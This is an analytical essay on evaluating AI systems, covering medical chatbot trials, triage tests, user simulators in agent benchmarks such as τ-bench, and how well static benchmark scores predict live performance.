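In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues split complete instructions from existing benchmarks into "shards". A simulated user revealed these during a conversation, starting with the general request and then adding one detail at a time. For instance, the user might ask "How long will it take to fill my pool?" and give the pool's size and the speed of the hose in later turns. This experiment produced the 39% drop mentioned earlier. Since the simulated user doesn't forget symptoms or misread advice, the drop suggests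 that the models themselves handled scattered information badly.

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people answer 396 MMLU questions by talking to one of two models. Across 7,336 conversations, a model's accuracy when it answered alone did not predict the accuracy of people using it. The two accuracies differed significantly in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. This weakens the idea that the medical result comes only from asking healthy people to act ill.

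Real patients also ask some questions that depend on facts the model cannot see. In *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need*, Bali, Arakawa and colleagues (2026) studied 73 people having surgery for skin cancer. While they waited, the patients practised dressing a mock wound and could ask questions of a voice assistant that a researcher operated behind the scenes. Of the 160 questions that needed an answer, 67 (41.9%), including "Is this the tape?", depended on something beyond the written procedure, such as what the patient was holding or had just done.

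Bali and colleagues then put the patients' questions to seven models. Giving the models the full 14-step procedure and a leaflet on aftercare reduced the average error rate from 68% to 55%, but even the best model got 39% wrong. The procedure also made six of the seven models more likely to move on to a later step before anything in the conversation showed that the patient had finished the current one. When the researchers repeated the test on six current models, explicit warnings against these mistakes reduced but did not eliminate them.

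Replaying recorded questions was a static test, but it still revealed a failure that an exam would miss, because the questions came from people in the middle of a task. A model that cannot see the tape could ask the patient to read the label, but the replay could not test whether this would have worked.

### What exam questions and simulated patients predicted

Bean and colleagues also checked whether a medical exam benchmark would have predicted their participants' results. They selected 236 multiple-choice questions that mentioned the conditions in their ten cases from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually reached the approximate pass mark of 60%, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with participants' results across the cases. In several instances, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while participants' accuracy was below 20%.

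The matching was fairly crude. There were 40 questions for pneumonia but only 6 for tinnitus, where a single question moves the score by 17 percentage points. Scores based on so few questions are noisy, which weakens any correlation. A question that mentions gallstones also may not test the ability to recognise them from someone's account of their pain. The comparison is good evidence that a high exam score doesn't guarantee good results with users, but weaker evidence that exam scores contain no useful information about those results.

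The other cheap test replaced the participants with simulated patients. GPT-4o played a patient with no medical knowledge, consulted one of the three models and then answered the usual two questions. Over 300 conversations, the simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, which made the models look considerably more helpful than they were to real people. The simulated patients' answers also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, either all ten patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

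Bean and colleagues also checked whether the simulation could at least predict which cases people would find hard. They fitted a line predicting real participants' accuracy on each case from simulated patients' accuracy. The slope was 0.33, so when simulated patients scored 30 points higher on one case than on another, real people tended to score about 10 points higher.

| Model | Slope for course of action | Slope for relevant conditions |
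|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

Bean and colleagues call the simulation only weakly predictive for the course of action and find no relationship for conditions. But a slope can be small even when the two sets of scores correlate fairly well, because it equals the correlation multiplied by the spread of the real scores and divided by the spread of the simulated ones. Most simulated scores were 0% or 100%, so their spread was very large, which makes the slope small.

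The margins allow a rough estimate of the correlation. Dividing a slope by its standard error gives a t value, and with ten cases r = t/√(t² + 8). If the margins are 95% confidence intervals, the correlations for the course of action are about 0.7 for GPT-4o, 0.6 for Llama 3 and 0.4 for Command R+. With only ten cases, the true value behind an estimate of 0.7 could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. The simulated patients may have had some value for finding the cases where people would choose the wrong kind of care, but they showed no such value for naming conditions.

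All these correlations compare cases, but someone choosing a chatbot needs to compare models, and three models are too few for that. They can finish in only six orders, so a test that measured nothing would still rank them correctly one time in six. All three also scored above 90% at naming conditions on their own, which left little difference between them to base a prediction on. Command R+ scored lowest on its own but mentioned a relevant condition to participants most often, though the margins of error in the conversations overlap.

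Ten cases and three models are enough to show that a test can badly overstate how much a system will help, but not to establish how well medical exams predict the helpfulness of AI models in general. The cases covered mostly common conditions, and no participant was frightened or in pain. A sick person may describe their own pain better than a stranger's, or may panic and leave out more, so it isn't clear which way the role play biased the results.

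### Have newer models closed the gap?

Rebecca Payne, the study's lead medical practitioner, said in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". Her claim goes further than a study of three models from 2024 can support. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but are unsure whether people using them will benefit.

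Newer models score very well on exams. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini answered 97.4% of a set of US licensing questions correctly. Progress is less clear in triage, the task of deciding how urgently someone needs care. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) ran 22 ChatGPT models ten times each on 45 cases. The best, o1-mini, reached 74% accuracy, and newer models were no better overall.

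Some newer models also miss urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 8% of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. None of these tests included a user.

Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, registered as NCT07250516, is the most useful comparison because it resembles the Oxford trial but used newer models. It enrolled 6,360 people between April and July 2025. Each person read one of 48 short cases and answered without help, then answered again after using either DeepSeek (v3 or r1) or a search engine. Comparing the two answers shows how much each person gained, which was not possible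 in the Oxford study. The researchers also tested four models and 33 doctors on the same cases.

The trial is complete, but its results do not seem to be public yet. The researchers excluded people who finished too quickly, with a cutoff of 180 seconds in the search group and 360 seconds in the DeepSeek group. The higher cutoff may simply reflect that using a chatbot takes longer, but it could also remove more of the careless people from the DeepSeek group and make the chatbot look better.

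Other trials test whether a better-designed chatbot can get the missing information out of people. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* is recruiting participants for a comparison between a structured interface and a standard one. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that asks about the person's situation before it answers, and participants in a blinded comparison rated it more helpful than an ordinary one. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared two versions of an agent that prepares people for a doctor's appointment against a chatbot given minimal instructions. The researchers offered the study to 5,960 US adults. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and about equally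 safe, and the agents' users more often felt prepared.

These results suggest that the structure of a conversation matters even when the user can say anything. But people can feel prepared without knowing what is wrong. In the Oxford study, people who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, even though they did worse at naming conditions.

*Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) describes a test in a real clinic, where doctors followed each chat live. The doctors corrected or added something in at most six chats, and no chat met the safety criteria for stopping it. The test had no comparison group. Even with no stops in 98 chats, the true rate of chats that meet those criteria could be as high as about 3%. These patients also had a doctor watching, unlike someone using a chatbot at home.

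We therefore don't know whether the gap between how well models perform alone and how well people perform when using them has narrowed since 2024. Exam scores have risen, but they were already high when the Oxford participants did badly.

### When an exam makes a chatbot look worse

A static test can also be too harsh. On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature that gives health guidance to the public. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 60 case descriptions and made 16 versions of each, varying details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had said the symptoms were nothing serious. ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four letters, which stood for levels of care from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department. In 51.6% of responses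 to clear emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

That percentage represents 33 failures in 64 responses, all from two scenarios. A severe asthma attack accounted for 28 of the failures, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, accounted for the other five. ChatGPT Health made no such error in 128 responses about four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis. Counting those responses would lower the rate to 17%. The results show a serious weakness with asthma, but two scenarios are a poor basis for estimating how often the chatbot misses emergencies in general.

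The study's scoring of mild cases is also open to question. When a patient had a sore throat and a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection, ChatGPT Health always recommended staying at home, which matched the doctors' answer. Without the test result, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 81% of responses, often because strep was possible. These responses counted as errors, though caution seems reasonable when the chatbot can't ask for more information.

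*Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) argues that the exam format caused many of the failures. The prompts told the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to choose a lettered answer even if it would normally ask a question. They also made it obvious that this was a test, which can change how a model behaves.

To isolate the effect of the letters, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave five models an asthma case 25 times with a forced choice of letters and 25 times with free text. With letters, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 0% of runs, GPT-5.2 in 16% and Gemini 3 Flash in 24%. In free text, all three recommended it every time. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. The clinical content was the same, so the letters alone must have hidden the advice three of the models would have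 given in their own words.

The effect was much smaller across the team's full set of 17 scenarios, where accuracy rose from 63.6% under exam conditions to 70.1% with messages the researchers call naturalistic. Language models, not patients, wrote these messages under a doctor's direction, and each test consisted of a single message with no follow-up. Two of the tested models also sorted the free-text answers into triage categories.

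Some of the team's own results count against blaming the format. When they used Ramaswamy and colleagues' original prompts, including the letters, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in all 32 runs. Removing the exam instructions from the original prompts did not reliably help. Two of the five models recommended emergency care with the complete asthma prompt, but none did in ten runs when the team cut it to the patient's own information. For ketoacidosis, four of the five models recommended emergency care with the complete prompt. With the shortened prompt, only one of ten runs clearly did, and the judges were split on two others.

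So the forced choice can make a model look dangerous when its free-text advice would be sound, but whether it does depends on the model and the exact wording. The reply doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because the team couldn't get access to it and tested other models. The two groups also disagree about how real users would affect the results. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite the Oxford study to argue that their test was, if anything, too easy, because real people leave out symptoms. Fraile Navarro and colleagues respond that a chatbot in real use can ask questions, so the error rate could be higher or lower. Settling this would require testing conversations, which neither group did.

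Ramaswamy and colleagues also described a patient who was having suicidal thoughts and had a method in mind. ChatGPT Health displayed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 responses when the description contained only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. This difference is harder to attribute to the letter-answer format, because both versions asked for a letter.

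## Can a simulated user stand in for a real one?

Most interactive tests use a user simulator, a language model that plays the customer, instead of a person. Like the simulated patients in the Oxford study, it can make a system look more helpful than it is. Testers use simulators anyway for practical reasons. *SimulatorArena* (2025) describes studies with people as costly, slow and hard to reproduce. Rabanser and colleagues' customer-service tests of 15 models come to 1,950 conversations. With people, at about nine minutes per conversation, that one comparison would take about 300 hours. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) puts the cost of simulating and automatically scoring a conversation at a few cents. A simulator can also play the same customer for every new model.

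### How τ-bench plays the customer

In τ-bench's original version, GPT-4 played the customer. It saw the customer's hidden instructions and the conversation, but not the agent's tool calls. In the task with the water bottle, the instructions also describe Mei Davis as in debt, sad and "very brief". The agent has 15 tools for the shop's database, and seven of them can change it. The tools enforce some of the shop's rules, for example by rejecting a payment method that isn't on file, but the agent has to follow the others on its own.

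The agent first has to find her order. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she can't have both. The agent should tell her that the return would save $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, and she should then choose the return. The agent earns a reward of 1 instead of 0 only if it also makes exactly one change to the database, returning the bottle with the refund going to the right credit card.

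Testing with a simulated user only works if each task has one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 Turbo agent and checked the tasks with low success rates for ambiguous instructions. As a result, the simulated customers know exactly what they want, including their second choice, but real customers often don't.

### The same tasks with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people in the US play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three conversations per task. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent, which was always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. It succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate users or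 people than with real people, which the researchers attribute to those models' trouble following complex role-play instructions.

Even the 63.6% may be too high. The researchers used GPT-5 to screen the human conversations and kept only those in which the person had played the part well, whereas a real shop also has to serve careless customers.

Simulators and people differed in four ways:

- **Style.** Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. Asked for a name and postcode, one person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, in the same role, wrote "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson" and went on in full sentences.
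- **Information.** Simulators packed in more details. A simulator might open with a full name, email address, order number and date, where a customer would just ask for help with a return.
- **Doubt.** GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate. A person who wanted to swap a luggage set for a red one asked "Is that even possible?" GPT-4o wondered if it was cursed and wrote that it was crossing its fingers.
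- **Reaction to problems.** When an agent had the wrong booking, a person twice replied "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to go ahead and add three bags to a booking that didn't match the trip.

The last difference is the least certain, because the researchers counted words such as "useless" and "instead" in all messages, not just those that followed an agent's mistake.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators give agents an "easy mode". That fits the higher success rates, but the study doesn't show which behaviour causes them. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) found that the most common way simulators broke their instructions was by giving information before the agent asked for it. This saved the agent about one tool call per successful conversation but had little effect on its success rate.

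The people in the study were also playing roles. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) instead compares simulated conversations with ones from a live customer-service system. The simulated conversations were substantially longer.

Zhou and colleagues built an index from 0 to 100 to summarise how closely a simulator resembles people. It averages six scores: four for different kinds of behaviour, one for how well the agent's success rates with the simulator match those with people on tasks of similar difficulty, and one for how well the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's. For each behaviour they measured, the score is twice the smaller of the simulator's and people's values, divided by the sum of the two, times 100. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48.

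The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. One group of human participants scored 92.7 when compared with another, so 92.7 is a more realistic ceiling than 100. More capable models weren't reliably better simulators. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, while the much smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1.

This index is a poor basis for choosing a simulator if the main goal is to predict success rates. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer, the agent's success rates differed from its rates with human customers by an average of 8.1 points across difficulty levels, the same as the gap between groups of people. Yet Claude's index was only 60.3, because it wrote so little like a customer. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best index but a gap of 11.9 points.

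### When the customer and the database disagree

After each conversation, participants in Zhou and colleagues' study said whether the agent had completed their task. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that received a reward of 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that received a reward of 1. That works out to about 68% of all conversations judged successful, close to the 63.6% that received a reward of 1. But the participants' judgments matched the reward in only about 53% of conversations, which is no better than chance.

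Some of these disagreements are harmless, because the agent was right to refuse what the customer wanted. One survey answer was that the task had failed because of a policy the agent had clearly explained, and 81% of the conversations given that answer earned the full reward.

The zero-reward conversations that people called successful are harder to interpret. Customers can't see the database, so a paid participant would never learn that the agent had sent a refund to the wrong card, which a real customer would discover days later. But some τ-bench tasks contain errors, and an agent can get 0 for solving the problem in another acceptable way.

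Bodhwani and colleagues asked three people to rate 150 conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, without knowing the outcomes. The raters found 40 of them satisfying, but 23 of those (57.5%) had failed the automatic check. Since 57.3% of the whole sample had failed, satisfaction did not predict success. A language model that could see the tool calls and the customer's goal was a better judge. Of the conversations it accepted, 20.0% had failed, compared with 40.2% of all those it scored. Access to this kind of information seems to matter a great deal when judging conversations.

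A shop can tell whether an agent handled an order correctly more reliably from the database than from the customer's rating, provided someone has checked the task's answer. The rating is more useful for judging whether the conversation was tolerable. The shop needs both scores because an agent that grants a refund the shop doesn't owe makes the customer happy but loses the shop money. When the scores conflict for no obvious reason, someone with access to the policy and the tool calls should read the conversation.

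Asking a language model for the customer's opinion doesn't solve the problem. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale, though it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

### Errors in both directions

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Jain and Sandhu found that changing the simulator shifted GPT-5.5's score by 15.2 points. Scores from tests with different simulators therefore aren't comparable.

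Seshadri and colleagues then recruited people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person did four of 18 retail tasks. The researchers had chosen three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, defined by how many of five simulated runs the agent had passed. The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with US participants, compared with 50.0% of the simulated runs.

That difference is modest, but the errors are larger when tasks are grouped by how many of the five simulated runs the agent passed. On tasks it had failed in all five, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks it had passed in three of the five, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time. Across the six groups, from zero passes to five, the gap between success rates with simulated users and with people averaged 15.1 points.

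Part of this pattern comes from sorting the tasks into levels based on so few runs. An agent with a 20% chance of passing a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks would have looked easier in a second set of runs with the same simulator. In a rerun with less polite simulated customers, 11 of the 18 tasks changed level. Chance distorts the middle levels less, so the overestimate there is better evidence of a real error, though each level has only three tasks.

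These results are compatible with the inflation that Zhou and colleagues found, since a simulator can overstate the average while understating success on some tasks. The amount of inflation also depends on the people in the comparison:

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulated runs |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
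| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The simulated average was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English but more than ten points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The difference between the two groups held after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It widened to 19 points among people aged 55 and over, though only 22 of them spoke AAVE. The differences between countries were not statistically significant. All the Standard American English speakers were White and all the AAVE speakers were Black, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the groups.

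Conversations with simulated users and with people also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations from each group and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of those with people. They blamed the user alone for 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of those with people. A developer who relied on simulated failures might work on the agent's tool use and overlook how it handles confused customers. But some of the confusion may come from the role play. In one task, the customer has $1,131 left on a card and must work through a chain of fallback options, which are harder for a role-player to keep track of than for a customer dealing with their own money and order.

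### Attempts to make simulators more realistic

Zhou and colleagues tried telling the simulator to behave more like a person. Their persona prompt asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, push back and get frustrated after errors. They compared it with the standard prompt on 50 tasks:

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
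| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages containing a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages changing approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |

The first two measures moved towards the human values and the other three moved away. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the average gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points. These results come from one prompt on one model, so a better prompt may exist.

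Seshadri and colleagues also had mixed results. Limiting politeness reduced the gap by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but increased it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator an Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced the gap for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the equivalent prompt for Kenya increased it by 8.6 points.

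In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) trained a system to write persona instructions based on real conversations. They tested it on 483 of the human conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the simulator, the instructions cut the error in the overall success rate from 21 points to 12. With GPT 5.4 Mini they made almost no difference, and with the small model Llama 3.1 8B they increased the error from 21 points to more than 30. Several competing persona methods also did worse than no persona.

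A simulator can sound more human and still be a worse test. *MIMESIS* (2026) makes the same distinction, between matching people's style and matching how hard they make the task for the agent. *SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) found this gap in search engines, where the usual check of how human a simulator looks had a correlation of only 0.09 with how well the simulator ranked the systems.

### Do simulators rank agents correctly?

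A shop choosing between agents may not need an accurate success rate, because a simulator that overstates every agent's success rate by the same amount still ranks the best one first. *SimulatorArena* offers some support for using simulators this way. When the simulators had profiles of real users, their ratings of AI assistants correlated at about 0.7 with people's ratings in maths tutoring and document writing. The two τ-bench studies with people can't test whether simulators rank agents correctly, because each used a single agent.

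Bodhwani and colleagues compared 25 agents, made from 14 models at different settings. A simulator talked to each agent, and a language model judged the conversations. The judge's ranking correlated at 0.94 with the ranking by automatic reward, and at 0.93 when the researchers used a different simulator. But when two agents' rewards differed by less than 0.1, the judge preferred the one with the lower reward 31% of the time. For agents further apart, it did so less than 1% of the time. No live users took part, so the study doesn't show whether either way of scoring simulated conversations would match a ranking by customers.

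A different team, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), compared simulators with real users in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. They took 351 sessions in which people had worked with an agent on projects such as web apps, games and designs, and had six simulators replay them with nine agents. The reference ranking of the agents came from real users' reactions in about 1,000 other sessions per agent.

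The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of agent pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. Nine agents make 36 pairs. The best simulator for ranking reached 0.67, or about 30 pairs right and 6 wrong. The simulator with the highest overall score, which also counts resemblance to real users, reached only 0.44, or about 26 right and 10 wrong. Guessing would get 18 right on average. These figures may be too high, because the same language model labelled both the real and simulated reactions.

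One replayed task shows how a ranking can go wrong. A user wanted a logo and banner for a video channel. One agent delivered the image files, and another only wrote prompts for making them elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

The team also planted ten faults in simulators, such as approving broken work or favouring one agent. A behavioural index from Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study detected none of them. The team's own measures detected all ten, but the team had also designed the faults.

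Zhou, Sun and colleagues propose using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes both easy and hard cases. Testers would report whether the ranking and main conclusions held up. The closer the agents are in performance, the more human conversations this check needs. With success rates around 64%, detecting a 10-point difference between two agents with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level takes about 360 human conversations per agent, and a 5-point difference takes about 1,450. A few hundred conversations could therefore show that a simulator badly overrates an agent, but they wouldn't settle the close comparisons that automated ranking is most likely to get wrong.

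## Do scores on question sets and agent tasks predict useful work?

Few buyers will pay for 1,450 human conversations per agent, but benchmark scores for every major model are free to look up. The best reason to trust those scores is that a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, even if one is a set of exam questions and the other an agentic task.

The research group Epoch AI relies on this pattern in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

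score = σ(a·(C − D))

where C is the model's general capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Epoch estimates these values together from all the known results, so it can put two models on the same scale even if they took different tests. If scores on different benchmarks rose and fell independently, one number per model would fit them badly.

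*Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) provides more direct support. It analysed about 100 public models and found that a few underlying dimensions accounted for most of the differences in their benchmark scores. Scores on simpler, non-agentic benchmarks also predicted how well models such as GPT-4 would do on agentic tasks.

A buyer can probably trust a static benchmark to rank a much stronger model above a weak one. But the models tested ranged from very weak to the best of their time, which makes high correlations easy to get, and their scores were compared with another benchmark, not with useful work.

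### Choosing among the leading models

Suppose the index correlated at 0.80 with success at a company's own work across all the models of the past few years. If scores on the company's shortlist are spread only 30% as widely as scores across all those models, the range restriction formula lowers the correlation to about 0.37. About 80% of the models in the top half on the index would also be in the top half at work when all models are compared, but only about 62% would be when the comparison is limited to the shortlist.

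Leading models do score this close together. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that five of them scored between 166 and 169 on the index in October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had 169, GPT-6.1 Sol had 168, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon had 166. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, from early September, had 157. That is nine points below Google's Gemini 4 Argon, three times the spread among the five leading models.

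The order within such a group also depends on which benchmarks are averaged. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives slightly earlier index values of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A software company that bought the model with the higher overall score would have picked the one that did worse on the relevant tests.

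The newer GPT-6.2 Astra has a similar profile on GDPx, a benchmark of professional tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank it first overall but call it bad at software engineering. General capability explains much of the difference between old and new models, but models released a few weeks apart differ more in what they are good at.

The index values also change over time. Between Lee's analysis and late October, GPT-6 Astra's score rose by three points and Fable 5.1's by two, presumably because Epoch had added results and re-estimated the scale. Most of the change was common to both models and didn't affect their order, but a one-point lead is too small to base a purchase on.

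### The same 120 tasks as questions and as live help

In *InteractiveWorld*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) changed little except the format of a test, using 120 everyday tasks such as clearing up a laboratory or finding a lost wallet.

In the live version, the model is an assistant in a pair of smart glasses. It sees what the wearer sees but can only talk. The wearer is simulated by Gemini 3.1 Pro and carries out the advice using 36 basic actions, such as grabbing and opening. A task passes only if everything ends up in the required place and state. The simulated wearer completed every task with a perfect assistant and none without an assistant.

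For the static version, the researchers stopped a recording of each task just before the assistant had to answer or act, and asked one question about the images so far. In one task, the wearer is about to put dough in the oven without cutting a cross in the top. The live assistant has to notice the mistake and speak up in time, while in the static version it is asked whether it should interrupt and what is wrong.

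Eight models took both versions. Their average results on the six kinds of task, with 20 tasks of each kind, were:

| Kind of task | Static questions | Live tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance (leading the wearer step by step) | 43.8% | 12.5% |
| Planning (scheduling under limits) | 48.1% | 18.8% |
| Accessibility (helping blind or low-vision users) | 52.5% | 31.3% |
| Decision (choosing between options) | 65.0% | 60.6% |
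| Prevention (warning before a mistake) | 67.5% | 28.1% |
| Finding (locating objects) | 46.9% | 26.3% |
| All tasks | 54.0% | 29.6% |

The format made little difference for decisions, which often depend on a single judgement, such as which of two quotes is cheaper. It mattered most for prevention, where the static question reveals part of the answer by suggesting that the model could interrupt. Fable 5.1, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol all answered 75% of the static prevention questions correctly, but in the live tasks they prevented the mistake 50%, 30% and 15% of the time, respectively.

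The totals imply that in at least 238 of the 960 combinations of model and task (25%), the model passed the task as a question but failed it live. Models also passed some tasks live that they failed as questions. Fable 5.1, for example, passed 17 of the 20 decision tasks live but only 14 as questions. A live assistant can ask the wearer to turn a package over to show the label, or correct its own mistake, but a model answering a static question has only the images it is given. Some static questions also didn't include enough evidence to answer them, and Wang and colleagues counted those as failures.

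Part of the overall gap has little to do with interaction, because the static question for a guidance task may ask only for the first step, while the live version requires the whole job. If steps are independent and mistakes can't be corrected, a system with a 95% chance of getting each step right has about a 60% chance of getting ten right. Within each kind of task, the success rate fell by about 43 percentage points from the shortest tasks to the longest (95% confidence interval 29 to 58), though the researchers caution that the longer tasks may also have been harder in other ways.

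The models often made mistakes that a static test could have caught. In failed live tasks, between 70% and 86% of each model's first errors came from misreading the scene or losing track of what had happened. A question about a picture can test whether a model reads a label correctly, but not how much a misread label harms the model's work over the next 20 instructions.

The researchers also stress the importance of communication. GLM 5.3 Flash and Fable 5.1 had almost the same average over nine abilities measured during the live tasks, but GLM scored 10 points lower on communication and passed 30.0% of the tasks, while Fable passed 41.7%. But this is only one pair, and across all 12 models in the live test, the pass rate correlates more strongly with the average of the nine abilities (about 0.82) than with communication alone (about 0.71).

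The simulated wearer doesn't seem to cause the low scores. When three people took over the wearer's role on 36 tasks, Fable 5.1 passed 15 or 16, compared with 13 with the simulation. These people were carrying out the assistant's instructions in the simulator, so the test doesn't show how the assistant would cope with wearers who have their own ideas.

### Did the questions predict the live results?

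For someone choosing an assistant, the order of the models matters more than the average gap:

| Model | Static questions | Live tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 61.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 58.3% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.5% | 30.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 54.2% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 28.3% |

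The model that scored highest on the static questions also did best in live testing. Static and live scores ranked 22 of the 28 pairs of models in the same order and 5 in the opposite order, with one tie. This is a decent result for a static test with one question per task.

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.53, but it depends heavily on one model. Without Opus 4.8, which came last on the questions by 12 points but sixth on the live tasks, the correlation would be about 0.89. With eight models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.53 runs from about −0.28 to 0.90. We therefore can't tell from this study whether static questions predict live performance very well or hardly at all.

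Models with close scores are hard to rank. The four models below Fable 5.1 have static scores within about four points of each other, and Opus 5 has the lowest static score of the four but the highest live score. Its live lead is also uncertain, because it passed only two more tasks than Muse Spark 1.1.

A buyer also couldn't get a live score by subtracting a fixed amount from the static one, because the static score was 11 points higher for Opus 4.8 and 31 points higher for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same researchers made both versions of the test and used the same scenes, so a general exam would probably have predicted the live results less well. Wang and colleagues also cite Verghese and colleagues (2025), who found that offline measures did not reflect how well assistants did with live users, though such studies have had only a handful of participants.

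An AI system can pass a live task and still help the user poorly. When Fable 5.1 successfully helped simulated blind or low-vision users, it led them through 6.75 times as many actions as they needed. A real user might have given up long before the end.

### One success or eight in a row

None of these percentages measure consistency. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on every attempt, it will succeed eight times in a row only about 17% of the time (0.8 to the eighth power). It would need about a 98.7% chance on each attempt to have a 90% chance of eight successes in a row.

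The pass^k measure from τ-bench is the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all k attempts, averaged across tasks. It helps distinguish agents that fail unpredictably from agents that always fail on the same tasks. Take two agents with an average success rate of 80%. The first has an 80% chance on every task, so its pass^8 score is 17%. The second always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so its pass^8 score is 80%. A shop might be able to use the second agent well by sending the kinds of request it can't handle to a person. It can't do that with the first, because any request might fail.

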